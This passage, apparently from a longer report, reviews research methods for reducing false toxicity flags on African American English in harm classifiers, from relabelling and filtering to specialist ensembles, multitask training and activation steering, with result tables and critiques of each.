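The models were small ones from 2018, and the tasks were unrelated to harm. The study also shows only that the information was present, not that a classifier used it. A harm classifier has to retain some information about AAE to interpret it, so perfect erasure may be the wrong goal. A more direct test is whether the same message gets the same score in both dialects.

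### Filtering and relabelling

Another option is to change which examples the model learns from, rather than the model itself. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several automatic methods on 86,000 tweets from the Founta collection.

One method trains two models together. A small model receives only the tweet's estimated dialect, and a larger one receives the whole tweet. Because the small model already accounts for what dialect predicts about the label, the larger one reduces the training error more by learning other patterns. The developer discards the small model after training.

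Other methods keep only a third of the training tweets. The most successful filter kept "hard" tweets, where a model remained unsure of the correct label throughout training. The idea is that a model can't label these tweets correctly by relying on a shortcut such as "AAE means toxic."

The team also tried relabelling AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic. They used GPT-3 to rewrite the tweets in white-aligned English, then ran a classifier on the rewritten versions. If the classifier labelled a version harmless, the team changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and three of the researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 changes.

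The table gives false positive rates on AAE tweets and the share of tweets flagged in a separate collection whose writers reported their race.

| Training data or method | AAE false positives | Black writers' tweets flagged | White writers' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Two models | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
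| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling produced the fewest AAE false positives and the smallest gap between Black and white writers, although it changed only 12% of the toxic AAE labels. The filter for hard tweets reduced AAE false positives but narrowed the racial gap only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The random third had a gap of 5.0 points, so filtering reduced the gap no more than discarding data at random. For the comparison by race, Zhou and colleagues assumed that both groups' tweets were equally toxic, as Sap and colleagues had with the same collection.

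Relabelling's advantage probably comes from working directly on the mistaken labels. It assumes that an AAE tweet and its translation should have the same label. That is reasonable for differences in grammar, but the researchers acknowledge that it fails when replacing a word, such as an identity term, changes the meaning. In one of their examples, GPT-3 turned "That n-word needs anger management" into "That guy needs anger management", and the classifier then labelled the tweet non-toxic. The new label is right if the writer used the n-word to mean "guy", as many AAE speakers do, but if an outsider wrote it as an insult, the translation removed the evidence. The researchers warn against using the method outside research, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE.

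The two-model method was also used to reduce reliance on swear words, with a small model that saw only how many each tweet contained. False positives on tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. False positives on tweets with neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Discouraging a model from using one shortcut may therefore make it rely more on another.

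### A separate classifier for AAE

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) uses dialect to decide which flagged posts to recheck, instead of hiding it. A general classifier first classifies every post. If it flags one, a dialect model estimates the probability that the post is in African American English (AAE). If that probability is at least 60%, a specialist model reclassifies the post, and its result is final. The team trained the specialist, a BERT model, first on unlabelled tweets by African American writers and then on the AAE posts in the harm datasets.

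Because the specialist receives only AAE posts that the general classifier has flagged, it can clear those posts but can't flag any others. Its only possible effects are fewer false positives and more misses on AAE posts.

The team tested the ensemble on two combinations of Twitter datasets, one labeled for toxicity in general and the other for hate.

| | General classifier: AAE / standard | Ensemble: AAE / standard |
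|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: harmless posts flagged | 30.0% / 4.6% | 27.7% / 5.2% |
| Toxicity: harmful posts missed | 0.8% / 15.6% | 1.6% / 15.2% |
| Hate: harmless posts flagged | 3.5% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 2.1% |
| Hate: harmful posts missed | 52.4% / 53.4% | 79.5% / 54.9% |

The ensemble helped slightly on toxicity, but it still flagged harmless AAE posts five times as often as harmless posts in standard English. On hate, it flagged under 1% of harmless AAE posts, a lower rate than for standard English, but it missed about 80% of the hateful posts in AAE, compared with 55% in standard English. People attacked in AAE would have lost protection, and many of them may be AAE speakers themselves.

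Halevy and colleagues argue that a higher miss rate on AAE can be a good sign, because annotators had labelled harmless AAE posts as harmful and a better model should disagree with them. They read all 17 AAE posts that one run of the ensemble had misclassified. Ten were misses, meaning posts labelled harmful that the ensemble classified as harmless, and they judged five of those harmless and two unclear.

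The other three misses were toxic posts that the dialect model had wrongly classified as AAE. One mocked Black people in what looks like an imitation of the dialect, and another told Haitians to kill themselves. The general classifier had flagged both, and the specialist cleared them. The team suspects that the specialist's AAE training data contained few attacks on Black people. A site that judges AAE posts more leniently therefore has to prevent attackers from getting the same treatment by imitating the dialect.

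Some of the reported gains are also very small. The ensemble reduced AAE false positives on the Founta data from 22.9% to 18.3%, but the test set had only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement is less than one tweet per run. For this reason the team also reported disparate impact, which here is the rate at which the ensemble cleared AAE tweets divided by the rate for standard English. The acceptable range was 0.8 to 1.2, and the ensemble scored 0.18 on the same data.

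The study also shows how a useless classifier can score well on a fairness measure. The team tested MinDiff, a method that penalises a model when its scores for harmless posts differ between dialects. On the hate data, the resulting model had an average false positive rate of 60% and an average miss rate of 40% in each dialect, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. But these averages, their spread and the F1 of 0.08 are all consistent with a model that flagged every post in six of its ten runs and no posts in the other four. The reported accuracy of 93% is not consistent with such a model.

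### Learning dialect alongside harm

A single model can also learn to recognize dialect while it learns to detect harm. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, used one shared encoder with a separate output for each task. Training alternates between the tasks, each of which updates the encoder. This trains the encoder to retain information about dialect, whereas adversarial training removes it.

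The researchers used about 45,000 social media posts labelled for five properties: whether the post is offensive, whether the offence is intentional, whether the post is lewd, whether it targets a group, and whether the writer belongs to that group. The posts had no dialect labels, so they trained a separate model to add them. In a balanced test, that model was right about 78% of the time.

They compared a model trained only on offensiveness with one trained on all five properties, each with and without dialect as an extra task. The results for offensiveness were:

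| Tasks in training | Harmless posts flagged: AAE / other | Offensive posts caught: AAE / other | Precision: AAE / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 37.2% / 19.0% | 91.8% / 89.3% | 82.6% / 86.0% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% / 19.3% | 93.8% / 89.1% | 83.6% / 85.7% |
| Five properties | 33.1% / 18.1% | 93.4% / 89.6% | 84.5% / 86.6% |
| Five properties and dialect | 35.3% / 18.9% | 93.5% / 89.6% | 83.6% / 86.1% |

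Adding dialect to the simplest model reduced its false positives on AAE by 1.8 points and helped it catch more of the offensive AAE posts. Halevy's ensemble could not have done both, since it can only clear flagged posts. But the five properties helped more than dialect, and adding dialect to them increased false positives. The model may have learned more from distinguishing offence from lewdness than from dialect labels.

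Equalized odds compares groups on both false positives and the share of offensive posts caught. In the simplest model, adding dialect narrowed the gap in false positives from 18.2 to 16.1 points but widened the gap in offensive posts caught from 2.5 to 4.7 points, because the model improved only on AAE. No group lost much, so a widening gap isn't always a reason to reject a method. The gap in precision, which predictive parity compares, narrowed from 3.4 to 2.1 points.

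Even the best model flagged 33.1% of harmless AAE posts, compared with 18.1% of other harmless posts. Spliethöver and colleagues also had to assume that the human labels were right. If annotators had marked harmless AAE posts as offensive, some of the posts counted as correctly flagged were harmless, and the model had learned the annotators' mistakes.

### Steering a language model

Unlike these methods, which all require training, *activation steering* changes a language model's internal values, or activations, while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied it to six open models that favoured standard English.

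The researchers first ran 7,000 pairs of matched AAE and standard English texts through each model. At each layer they subtracted the activations for the standard English text from those for the AAE text, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a "dialect direction" v. To choose where to intervene, they disrupted the model's input at the AAE features and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They selected the four layers where this did most to shift the model towards continuing AAE text in AAE. While the model was running, they replaced the activations h at those layers with

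h + β × w × v,

where w gives more weight to the more influential layers and β sets the overall strength.

The method moves the activations towards those that AAE text produces, rather than erasing dialect. This makes the model more likely to treat AAE as a normal way to write. Before steering, the models gave the AAE and standard versions of a text the same sentiment label in 51% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. Steering raised this to 63% to 86%. It changed scores on two tests of general knowledge and mathematics by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

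The study tested sentiment, which is a related judgement, but not harm classification. Agreement between dialects doesn't show that either label is right, since a model that called every text neutral would have perfect agreement. A developer who steered a guard model would need correct harm labels for texts in both dialects to check whether it had stopped flagging harmless AAE posts or started missing threats.

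### Suppressing slurs

Suppressing a feature that is part of the meaning makes a classifier miss more harmful text. Halevy and colleagues also tested explanation regularization, which estimates how much particular words contribute to a score and penalises the model if they contribute too much. They hoped the model would then rely more on the words around the n-word and AAE's use of "ass" as part of a pronoun.

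On the hate data, one version of this method reduced false positives on AAE only from 3.5% to 2.9%. It also missed more hateful posts, with the share rising from 52% to 69% in AAE and from 53% to 72% in standard English, and F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.39. The results for AAE varied considerably between runs, but the loss in standard English was much larger than the variation. A fall in false positives is also weak evidence that a model has learned to tell friendly uses of slurs from attacks, as the reclamation clause in ShieldGemma's policy showed.

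The data may contain too few friendly uses of a slur for a model to learn to tell them from harmful ones, and removing the slur's influence can't make up for the missing examples. Zhou and colleagues' test set had 553 tweets with slurs, reclaimed words or outdated terms for minorities. The ordinary classifier flagged 85.7% of the harmless ones, and the best method flagged 71.4%. The published percentages fit a total of just 14 harmless tweets, so the best method flagged two fewer than the ordinary classifier.

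A classifier would do better with the missing context, such as whether the writer belongs to the group that the slur refers to. Group membership was one of Spliethöver and colleagues' five properties. A model trained on that property alone never identified a member, so its F1 was zero. Adding dialect raised it to 0.11, and training on all five properties raised it to 0.24. At 0.24, the model either found no more than 24% of the posts by members or was right in no more than 24% of the cases where it identified one. As the 1,000-post example showed, wrong guesses about identity quickly cancel out the benefit of knowing it, so a classifier this inaccurate can't supply the missing context.
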